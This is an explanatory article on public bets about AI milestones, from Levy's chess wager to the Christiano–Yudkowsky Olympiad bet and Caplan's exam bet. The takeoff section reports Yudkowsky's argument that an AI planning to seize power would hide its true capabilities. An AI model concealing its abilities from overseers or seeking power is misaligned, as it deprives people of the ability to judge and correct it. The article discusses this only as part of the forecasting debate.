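# Public bets on AI milestones: what they test, how they are settled and what they have shown

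## What is a public bet on an AI milestone, and what is it meant to achieve?

A public bet on an AI milestone is a wager between named people, on published terms, about whether artificial intelligence will do a specific thing by a set date. Both sides must be able to check the outcome. Typical bets are about whether a program will beat a chess master, whether a model will reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (the subject of a bet between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky), or whether a country's output will grow faster than a stated rate. The bettors are mostly computer scientists, economists and commentators who disagree about how fast AI is moving, where it will stall or how dangerous it will become. The stake may be money, a donation to charity or just an agreement to credit the other side with the better forecast.

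Public bets are related to prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. In a prediction market, anyone may trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the current price serves as a collective probability. In a forecasting tournament, many people submit probabilities for the same list of questions and the organisers score their accuracy, so nobody has to find an opponent. One form can supply questions for another, as when the forecasting platform Metaculus turned the economist Bryan Caplan's personal bets into questions for its users.

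### The parts of a bet

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, proposed betting as a reform of science in *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990). In his example, John bets Mary $5, at even odds, that it will rain next Monday. They don't entirely trust each other, so they put the bet in writing and each give $5 to Frank, who will give the full $10 to the winner. The bet has a proposition (rain), a deadline (Monday), odds (even), stakes ($5 each) and a means of payment (Frank already holds the money). They haven't named a judge, but they would need one only if the result were unclear, as with a light drizzle. Hanson suggests that if a bank replaced Frank, it might pay a local meteorologist to decide.

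Predictions about AI are usually too vague to settle a bet. For example, nobody can observe whether "machines will soon reason like mathematicians" has come true. Someone first has to turn the prediction into an event that people can observe by a set date, which forecasters call operationalisation. They then have to write down the resolution criterion, the rule that decides who has won. Long deadlines also add counterparty risk, the chance that the loser cannot or will not pay years later.

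### Odds, stakes and implied probability

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether a robot will cook a three-course meal in a kitchen it has never been in before the end of 2030. Ana puts the chance at 60% and Ben at 20%. They agree on a $100 pot, with Ana putting in $40 and Ben $60. If the robot succeeds, Ana gains $60, and if it doesn't, she loses $40. By her estimate, her average gain is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = $20. By Ben's estimate, his average gain is also $20 (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60). Some other splits of the pot would also leave both expecting to gain, but one would expect to gain more than the other.

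| Ana puts in | Ben puts in | Ana expects to gain | Ben expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $70 | $30 | $10 |
| $40 | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| $55 | $45 | $5 | $35 |

The two expected profits always add up to $40, which is the 40-point gap between their probabilities applied to a $100 pot. Any split between 20/80 and 60/40 looks profitable to both. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) make this point about what they call a gentleman's bet. The actual money is zero-sum, so if the true chance is 30%, Ana loses $10 on average on the $40/$60 bet and Ben gains it.

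An outsider can work out a probability from the stakes. Someone who risks *s* to win *t* breaks even on average when the probability of winning is *s*/(*s* + *t*), which is called the implied probability of the bet. Ana risks $40 to win $60, so hers is 40%. Racing odds convert the same way. In an example from Aldous and Bruss, $7 on a horse at 4-to-1 against wins $28 or loses $7, so the implied probability is 7/35, or 20%. The implied probability is a loose lower bound on the bettor's own estimate. An outsider who sees Ana accept can infer that she thinks the robot's chances are better than 40%, but not whether she would say 41% or 99%. If she has hedged the bet somewhere else, the outsider may not be able to infer even that.

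If Ana and Ben set the odds at the midpoint of their stated probabilities, each has a reason to misstate their own. By announcing 50% instead of 60%, for example, Ana lowers the midpoint and gets better odds. *Even Odds*, an essay from the rationalist forums where many AI bets began, derives a rule and shows that it is fair and removes this incentive. In the essay's example, one person stakes $13.28 against the other's $2.72, an implied probability of 83%. A rule based on squared errors has both properties. If the robot succeeds, Ana's 60% was off by 0.4 and Ben's 20% by 0.8. The squares are 0.16 and 0.64, and Ben pays Ana the difference times $100, or $48. If the robot fails, the squares are 0.36 and 0.04, and Ana pays Ben $32. Ana's announcement affects only her own error, and her expected squared error is smallest when she announces the probability she believes, so she gains nothing by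 misstating it.

A bet can be scored by the money won or by how strongly the outcome supports one view over the other. The likelihood ratio measures that support as the probability of the observed outcome under one view divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence.

- If the robot cooks the meal, the ratio is 60/20, or 3 to 1 for Ana's view: about 1.6 bits.
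- If it does not, the ratio is 80/40, or 2 to 1 for Ben's view: exactly one bit.

That calculation does not depend on the stakes. A $10 bet and a $10,000 bet on the same event provide the same evidence about whose view was better, as long as each side's probability is the same in both bets.

### The case for betting

Hanson thought academics earn publications, grants and tenure for telling a good story to the current insiders, and that being proved right later matters much less. He wanted them to gain credit for being right and lose it for being wrong, in a ratio that depended on how unusual their position was, as a bet already does. He found a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians shut out of the medical schools challenged their rivals to divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals, with 300 florins going to the winner.

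Hanson's better example is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift his contemporaries dismissed as impossible. Hanson imagines Wegener offering to bet a token sum at 1-to-4 odds, which implies that the theory has at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists could then leave that figure unchallenged and concede that a one-in-five chance of something so important deserved research, or they could bet against him and drive it down. They could not make him go away by ignoring him. Hanson wanted people to bet only on claims they insist others should accept, not on every idea they suggest. When people say they are too cautious to gamble at all, he replies that anyone can afford to risk $10 a year.

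Hanson mainly wanted a market in such claims, where a price of $3.20 for a coupon worth $10 if it rains would imply a 32% chance of rain. This idea has since had a fair test. Before researchers tried to repeat 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, they ran a prediction market on which would hold up, and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) that the market did a very good job. This result supports prices set by many traders, but it doesn't carry over directly to a bet between two people, where no third person can correct a bad price.

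Tabarrok's own argument concerns the two people. In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model gave Barack Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 of winning re-election, offered to bet one of his critics. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, thought the offer unseemly and feared that it would make him look partisan. Tabarrok answered in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a forecaster who means his odds should take either side of a modest bet at those odds, and could let a coin decide which. He would then have an interest in being accurate and none in who won. (The coin does more work than it seems to. A critic free to choose a side would choose the one on which he knew something Silver didn't.)

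The tax in Tabarrok's title is the money a pundit expects to lose by betting at odds he announced but doesn't believe. If he announces 90% for effect but privately believes 60%, a bet at his announced figure risks $90 to win $10, and by his private estimate he loses 0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 10 = $30 on average. A pundit who really believes 90% expects to break even, so willingness to bet becomes a signal of honest belief. Tabarrok later added, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, that a tax also reduces the supply of what it taxes, because people who may have to bet think harder before they speak.

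Bryan Caplan, a colleague of both men at George Mason, turned the practice into a half-joking code of conduct. Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), modelled on an oath from *Game of Thrones*, commits the bettor, when challenged, to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant". Refining may be the most useful of the three, since a challenge can expose a vague claim without any money changing hands. Under the oath, bettors must state their reservations when they make the bet, not after they lose it. Losers must pay promptly and must not protest that they were "really right". Winners must not shame losers, who the oath says have more honour than people who never risk anything.

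One of his readers raised an objection the same day. Somebody knows more than you do about almost any subject, so if you offer to bet on all your opinions, the people who accept will tend to be those who know you are wrong. Economists call this adverse selection. Hanson had similarly advised declining odd bets proposed by strangers, because the offer itself suggests that the stranger may know something you don't. A sincere person may therefore refuse a bet, which makes refusal weaker evidence of bluster than Tabarrok's tax implies.

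None of the three claims that a single bet proves much. Caplan writes in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, that most individual bets are only slight evidence, while a long record is telling. In the model of Aldous and Bruss, two people with unbiased but imperfect estimates bet at the midpoint and buy contracts in proportion to the advantage they think they have. The first person's average gain is κ(σ_B² − σ_A²)/4, where κ sets the size of the bets and σ_A and σ_B are the typical errors of the two estimates, so the better estimator profits on average. If Ana's typical error is 10 percentage points, Ben's is 20, and each buys a hundred $1 contracts for every 10 points of perceived edge, Ana's average profit is $7.50 a bet, but a typical bet swings by about $50 either way. She needs many bets before her results reliably reflect her skill rather than luck.

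### David Levy's chess bet

The first famous bet on AI predates this theory. In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, played a friendly game against John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of the field, at a party in Edinburgh during a conference on machine intelligence. After Levy won, McCarthy remarked that within ten years a program would be able to beat him. *The Levy Bet*, by Levy and Newborn (1982), reports that Levy replied with something like "put your money where your mouth is" and offered to bet £500. Their host, the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, immediately took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

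Levy was earning £895 a year. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was absolutely certain of winning, but betting at even stakes implied only that he thought his chances were better than half. Others soon joined the bet. Seymour Papert of MIT thought ten years was far too long and wanted to bet on five. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and took £250 from him on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, added another £250, and around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. Michie also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to build, and none of these bets were written down.

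The decisive match came at the end of the ten years, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day. Levy nearly lost the first game but drew it. He won the next two by what he called doing nothing, but doing it carefully. He played quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. Needing only half a point more, he tried sharp tactical play in the fourth game and lost. He returned to his earlier approach and won the fifth, for a score of 3½–1½. A program had now beaten Levy at chess, as McCarthy's remark literally predicted, but Levy still won the bet because he and the opponents who paid treated the whole match, rather than a single game, as the test.

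Three of the four paid, but Kozdrowicki never did. McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque, saying he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to do the job and all the progress had come from "brute force" searches through enormous numbers of positions. Under Caplan's oath, he would have had to say this in 1968.

In 1973 Levy had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but by the time he won the bet he had changed his mind. A few weeks after the match, Levy (1978) told readers of *The Spectator* that it had been far harder than he had dreamed possible when he made the bet, and that a program might well be world champion "within a decade or two". He still took a new $1,000 bet for another five years, and won it in 1984 against the program Cray Blitz. He wanted no more bets after that, but he kept open a $5,000 prize, most of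 it from *Omni* magazine, for the first program to beat him in a match. Deep Thought won it in 1989, four games to nil, as Levy had predicted beforehand. This came 21 years after the original bet, in which McCarthy had predicted it would take ten. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

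## What did Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on, and who won?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for teenagers, by 2025. Both had worked for years on keeping powerful AI under human control, Christiano at OpenAI and then at his own research centre, and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. They disagreed about whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly, and they spent months looking for something to bet on. The bet they chose tested their disagreement less directly than Levy and McCarthy's bet on computer chess had tested theirs. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. They bet for credit as forecasters, not for money. Yudkowsky won when an AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

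### The dispute about takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of just under 3% a year, while a four-year doubling needs about 19%. If Christiano is right, people will live through several years of obviously rapid growth before AI becomes powerful enough to double output in a single year. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

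Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, which will still be very valuable. Once investors pay for it, thousands of people will look for improvements, and a small team will rarely find a huge one that everybody else has missed. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Before any system is great at that job, mediocre ones will already have sped up research.

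Yudkowsky thinks that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. His example is a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 others on average but runs away if it produces 1.001. He also points out that chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but no nuclear technology. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, whereas AI companies will work directly on making AI useful and will take any easy gains. Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and their other abilities were a by-product. He took this as evidence that a modest change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities.

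Yudkowsky also doubted that economic statistics would give any warning. He argued that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars worked, and that an AI planning to seize power would have a reason to hide how capable it was. He thought it most likely that growth would stay at about 5% a year and then everybody would die.

Whether takeoff is slow or fast affects what people should do now. Alexander explains that a slow takeoff would give researchers time to experiment on weaker systems and governments time to react, although no single actor would be in control. In a fast takeoff, safety methods would have to be ready before anyone had a dangerous system to test them on.

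### The search for a testable difference

In the autumn of 2021 the two men and several colleagues argued in a chat channel. Christiano offered to bet on practically anything to do with AI, including benchmarks, translation and industrial robots. Yudkowsky had trouble accepting because he too expected most trends to continue over the next year. He said that each of them regarded his own view as the one that fitted ordinary reality. Alexander observes that "these worlds look the same until you are dead", since Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden death.

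Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposed betting on how many of a set of performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked this in principle but doubted that the two sides would ever agree on what counted as a break. He also expected companies to optimize for the benchmarks, which would keep the scores on trend while making them a worse measure of real ability.

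Yudkowsky tried naming events that would fit Christiano's view of the future better than his own. They were somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model, the world economy doubling in four years, and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year (in the chat he had said $20 million). Yudkowsky himself pointed out that Christiano could win bets on these events but had no date by which he could lose them, because he wasn't committed to any of them happening soon.

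Christiano didn't accept all of them. When the list came up again in the comments on his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he said he never expected many programmers to earn $10 million, and that a $10 trillion training run would come only after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win only if growth jumped so suddenly, for instance from under 10% one year to 50% the next, that the economy had no time for a four-year doubling before the world ended. Yudkowsky would therefore collect just before the end, and otherwise could hardly collect before 2045. Christiano wrote, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined," and suggested softer versions of the items on the list, such as whether anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run.

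They came closer to a bet on how much difference a single invention could make. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing, and more surprised each year as the field became more crowded. Yudkowsky thought he would easily win a bet on that, and asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Christiano looked up the translation results in the original paper and conceded the point. The gain was about tenfold for English to French and closer to a hundredfold for English to German, far more than he had expected. But a bet on the next invention of this kind would have needed an agreed measure of how crowded a field was, and a laboratory willing to publish how much computing its rivals' methods would have needed to catch up.

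In November Yudkowsky thought a new program called EfficientZero had provided a test of their disagreement. It had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, whereas MuZero, a well-known system from Google DeepMind, had trained on 200 million. If true, he said, this was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. The two programs hadn't reached the same level of play, though, and the pseudonymous researcher Gwern put the real gain at about fourfold. Christiano said that gains of four times, two times and four times in successive years were the kind of progress he expected. DeepMind soon published a similar result, which suggested that outsiders hadn't got ahead of it. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was no challenge to Christiano and granted him a "Bayes point". The concession had little consequence for him, because they had written nothing down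 beforehand. If the gain had been a hundredfold, Christiano could have said (as he had begun to) that hardly anyone had been working on that benchmark.

One bet they considered and abandoned was on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Yudkowsky thought that a machine proof arriving before any economic boom would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one in three chance of an automated proof before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 90%. Yudkowsky wouldn't go that high. He was confident that the boom wouldn't come before the end of the world, but much less confident that anyone would get round to the proof. Christiano then said that a proof coming first wouldn't surprise him very much, since he expected 7% growth to come late in AI's development,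 and they dropped the bet.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with AI, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. There is no sign of sustained growth of 7%. At the probabilities Christiano suggested, one-third for himself and 90% for Yudkowsky, the proof would have given a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, or 1.4 bits, more than either man stood to gain from the Olympiad. But Yudkowsky never agreed to the 90%, and the bet would also have needed a definition of "automated".

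### The forecasts

The Olympiad sets six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, and about one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. A group of researchers had already issued an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win gold, and forecasters on Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that one would do so by 2025. When somebody quoted this figure to Yudkowsky, he was amused and said his own was "at least 16%", but that he would have to look into the matter before saying how much higher.

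Christiano had taken part in the competition in 2008. At first he thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach and gave it a 4% chance. Then he went through the ten papers from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. Gold looked unlikely on four and tough but possible on another four, and he could imagine the program winning it on the other two. He had forgotten how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept the 4% for a more specific claim, that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper.

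In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a system that could prove some competition problems, Christiano published the final probabilities. They covered the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and the AI had to be built before the Olympiad it was judged on.

- Christiano gave 8% to an AI winning gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits, and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.
- Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to gold and no figure for the hardest problem.

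Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky might want to give a higher probability. He said that if Yudkowsky wanted more than a factor of two in credit for being right, he should say so in advance and lose correspondingly more for being wrong. After emailing him, Christiano took Yudkowsky's probability to be exactly 16%.

The score depends on the ratio of their two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would score one bit, because he had given that outcome 16/8, or twice, the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would score about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92/84, or 1.095 times, the probability Yudkowsky had. One reader converted this into a money bet in which each man starts with 1,000 units of credit and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If an AI wins gold, Christiano finishes with 667 and Yudkowsky with 1,333, twice as much. If none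 does, Christiano finishes with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963.

Yudkowsky therefore won a bet on something he thought was five times more likely not to happen than to happen. Christiano was uneasy about this from the start. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion and his own was nearer to even odds. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make some extremely surprising predictions, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

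### What Christiano said he would conclude

The most useful part of the post is Christiano's statement, more than three years before the result, of how far a gold medal would change his views. He gave transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and said that gold might raise this to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that gold would suggest progress depended more on who bothered to put in the engineering effort and less on gradually scaling up models. He thought it would also be slight evidence for Yudkowsky's general view that the future is hard to predict.

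The takeoff figures imply two probabilities that he didn't write down. If gold had an 8% chance overall and would raise the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, then its chance must have been about 13% in worlds with a hard takeoff and about 6% in the rest. Gold would therefore be roughly 1.2 bits of evidence for a hard takeoff. No gold by 2025 would have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

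Christiano called the bet "mostly just a brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would provide little evidence on the main things he and Yudkowsky disagreed about, which were whether trends can be extrapolated and whether progress is smooth in crowded and profitable areas. Theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and was neither crowded nor profitable. He gave perhaps a 20% chance to a silver or bronze medal, which he said would not change his views or earn Yudkowsky any credit. If an AI won gold in some years but couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would change his views in the same direction but by less.

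Christiano's first draft had gone further, and proposed that if Yudkowsky won, his weight relative to Christiano's should double in any average of their opinions. A reader objected that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable, given how little time either had put into the question. A commenter added that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, which was imperfect evidence about whose model of the world was right. Christiano largely agreed, said that neither had particularly careful views on the question, and moved the proposal to a footnote.

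### The wording

Yudkowsky and Christiano stated the bet in slightly different terms. The Grand Challenge required the AI's developers to release it as open source before the first day of the competition. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he would stand by a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, as shown, for example, on past problems the system hadn't trained on. Christiano didn't care about open source either. But when he wrote up the bet, he kept the Grand Challenge's other condition, that the AI must exist before the Olympiad it is judged on, and Yudkowsky never corrected him.

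Suppose a laboratory had finished a model in October 2025 and shown that it could solve that July's Olympiad paper. Yudkowsky could have claimed a win and Christiano could have denied it, both with some justification. There was similar confusion in a prediction market on the play-money site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its title at first said "by 2025" and from July 2024 said "by the end of 2025". Early in 2025, traders argued over whether one of OpenAI's new models could settle the question by solving the 2024 paper, given some assurance that it hadn't seen the answers. One trader thought this would settle the bet at least in spirit. Another replied that a model finished after July 2024 hadn't been built before the 2024 Olympiad. Christiano commented that he would judge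 only on the 2025 competition. Yudkowsky, asked in the same market how he would rule on edge cases, said he expected that he and Christiano would work out how the bet had settled from their own viewpoints.

Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano posted a long set of rules under the market. He said he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15 had fully solved enough problems to earn gold.

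He allowed proofs in ordinary language or in any formal system, where a computer can check each step. People often have to translate the problems into the formal language first, and a careless translation can reveal part of the solution. He would accept a translation if a human contestant would find it no easier than the original. If a problem asked for a number as well as a proof, the AI had to find the number itself. There would be no partial credit. He expected companies to mark their own scripts and would accept the result if it looked defensible, because he didn't want to quibble over six points versus seven.

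The time limit was four and a half hours for each day's three problems. Laboratories don't always publish how long a system took, so he worked out what he would assume. Suppose an AI solves problem 4 almost instantly, solves problem 5 in two hours and fails on problem 6, and the laboratory doesn't say how long it spent on problem 6. He would divide the remaining time evenly between problems 5 and 6, allowing two and a quarter hours for each, so a two-hour solution to problem 5 would count but a three-hour solution would not.

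He worried more about repeated attempts, because a company that ran a hundred systems, or one system a hundred times, could report whichever run reached gold. So the company had to write the software, build the computer cluster and choose the settings before the competition. The system could generate any number of candidate proofs within the time limit, but it had to choose one to submit. A hundred different companies could still make one attempt each, and any of them could decide the bet. If a company announced its result within a week of the Olympiad, he would give it the benefit of the doubt about whether it had changed the system after seeing the problems.

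Christiano hoped that both men would judge by his version, which was more precise and was what he had been forecasting. He said he would have given about 10% to the looser version, "end of 2025". If Yudkowsky claimed victory on an attempt made late in the year, Christiano wrote, "I don't love it but it's not crazy". In that case, the two would have been predicting different events.

### Silver in 2024

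The first serious attempt came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaProof wrote formal proofs and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of the threshold for gold.

The systems missed gold by one point, and they would also have exceeded the time limit, since they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others. Christiano had said in 2022 that a silver medal would change nothing.

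In his rules post, he wrote that his main worry had been a fairly traditional theorem prover that could solve the easy problems, geometry, and certain kinds of algebra and number theory, and so win gold in a year when the threshold was 28 or lower. He called this a pretty good match for what had happened in 2024, and estimated that such a prover would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

### Gold in 2025

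On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that, according to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in natural language. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked the proofs. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, whose proofs the Olympiad's own coordinators had marked.

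These results met the conditions Christiano had posted. The announcements came within a week of the competition, the models had kept to the time limit, and with five complete solutions, partial credit didn't matter. The proofs were in ordinary language, so the rules about formal translation didn't apply. The result also satisfied both versions of the deadline, "before the Olympiad" and "end of 2025". On the day of OpenAI's announcement, with the Manifold price at 93%, a reader commented under the original post that it didn't quite count yet but was "pretty close to 'EY wins'". Christiano then confirmed the result and the market resolved to yes.

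Christiano had already explained in the rules post where he thought his forecast went wrong. The main reason he gave was that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also blamed himself for overrating the difficulty of tasks he knew personally, and for starting with such a low estimate that his wish to be consistent lowered his final figure. He mentioned adverse selection too, since Yudkowsky had picked the claim of Christiano's that he most disagreed with. That is a fair way to find a bet, but the Olympiad forecast wasn't a random sample of Christiano's opinions about AI.

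Another reader returned to the thread after the result and admitted they had lost track of what the two models behind the disagreement were.

### The hardest problem

Christiano's other forecast did better. His odd rule for choosing the hardest problem turned out to matter. The hardest was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. He thought machines would struggle most with combinatorics.

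| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest under the rule | Did an AI solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics, unsolved | Algebra, solved | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory, solved | Combinatorics, unsolved | Problem 6 | No |

In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants managed. But under the rule, problem 3 counted that year, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The AI systems failed on problem 3, and they had overrun the time limit, so a solution wouldn't have counted anyway. The result would therefore look like a loss for Christiano only to someone who remembers his forecast as "an AI won't solve problem 6". That problem was a functional equation, a kind of algebra he had listed among the easier sorts for machines, and a trader in the Manifold market thought AlphaProof had arguably got lucky with it. In 2025 problem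 6 was about covering a large grid with rectangular tiles, which is combinatorics, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind solved it.

The event to which Christiano gave 4% didn't happen. He gets very little credit for this, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. If Yudkowsky had said 12%, for instance, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.96/0.88), or about an eighth of a bit, compared with the whole bit he lost on gold. The forecast is more interesting as a check on his reasoning. In 2022 he explained that he was most confident about hard, improvised combinatorics, and that he had to give gold a higher probability because medals depend so much on luck. With four Olympiads to try, one of the papers was fairly likely to be easy, and that possibility accounted for most of his 8%.

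Some readers had told him that his two figures were too close together. One, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, said that existing software could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra. He thought a specialised program might score 35 points in a favourable year like 2015 without coming close to solving problem 6. The reader was right that gold was a much easier target, though the systems that won it in 2025 were language models, not the specialised solvers he had in mind.

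### What the gold medal showed

The 2025 exam was the kind Christiano had feared. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 five of the six were easy or medium on Chen's scale, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was "brutal", a grade Chen had given to just two other problems in that period. The models solved the first five and failed the brutal one, which placed their ability somewhere in the very wide range between medium and brutal. Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable at the kinds of problems they could already sometimes solve, and that the medal was not a sign of a new capability.

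This affects how far anyone should have changed their mind about AI in July 2025, but Yudkowsky still won the bet, which was on gold. Both men's probabilities already allowed for a lucky exam paper, or should have. By Christiano's own statement, gold without the hardest problem justified less than the full move from 25% to 40% on transformative AI and from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff. Epoch AI's reading soon went out of date as a guide to the limits of AI in mathematics, because sixteen months later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

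The evidence on takeoff itself can be read as supporting either side. Silver came a year before gold. The two laboratories that reached gold were among the best funded in the world and got there within days of each other, and Wei stressed that OpenAI hadn't used a narrow method built for the task. This seems to fit Christiano's view that a mediocre version precedes a good one and rivals stay close together. But the best publicly available model tested on the 2025 paper scored about 31% of the points, while OpenAI's unreleased model scored 83%, and a week before the announcement traders still put the odds of gold at about even. People who follow the field closely experienced the result as a jump. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that such jumps would keep happening, and that somebody would always be able to find a smooth curve behind them afterwards.

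Alexander wrote in 2022 that he hadn't followed the many arguments connecting the Olympiad to the wider disagreement, but that if an AI won, readers should "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess". A small update towards Yudkowsky still seems about right.

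## What happened when sceptics of fast progress bet on exams, benchmarks and research mathematics?

Christiano, who gave AI an 8% chance of Olympiad gold, was one of several forecasters in the early 2020s who underestimated its progress. Other sceptics of fast progress bet against AI passing a professor's economics exams, reaching two of seven technical milestones, and writing papers good enough for a leading mathematics journal. They conceded the milestone and mathematics bets years before the deadlines. Bryan Caplan, who made the exam bet, hasn't conceded, but within three months he put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15%.

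### Caplan's exams

At the end of 2022 Alex Tabarrok told Caplan that existing AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm and marked it at 31 out of 100, a D. He thought this was worse than the enthusiasm had led him to expect, and suspected that enthusiasts were picking out the best answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared him to someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a similar point, recalling in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier an AI usually couldn't write even a coherent answer to an economics exam question. He challenged Caplan to a bet, and Caplan, who had won his last 24 bets, accepted.

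Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By January 30, 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which gets one attempt at each. He will mark the answers as if a student had written them. If the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise, Barnett owes him $500. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist he and Caplan both accept, who can throw out the exam and substitute the next most recent one. If more than four exams are thrown out, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

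Barnett paid his $500 at the start, which protected Caplan against counterparty risk, but Barnett has to trust Caplan to pay in 2029. Barnett also loses if death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, because Caplan's heirs then keep the money. Caplan wrote that they had adjusted the terms for expected inflation, though he didn't show how. Leaving that adjustment aside, $500 invested at 4% a year would grow to about $633 in six years. Barnett would then need a 63% chance of collecting $1,000 (both stakes) to break even, not the 50% that equal stakes suggest.

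Caplan later said that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam is a coin toss between an A and a B, the AI has a 7 in 64 (11%) chance of getting at least five As. Caplan would then have had an 89% chance of winning and an average profit of about $390.

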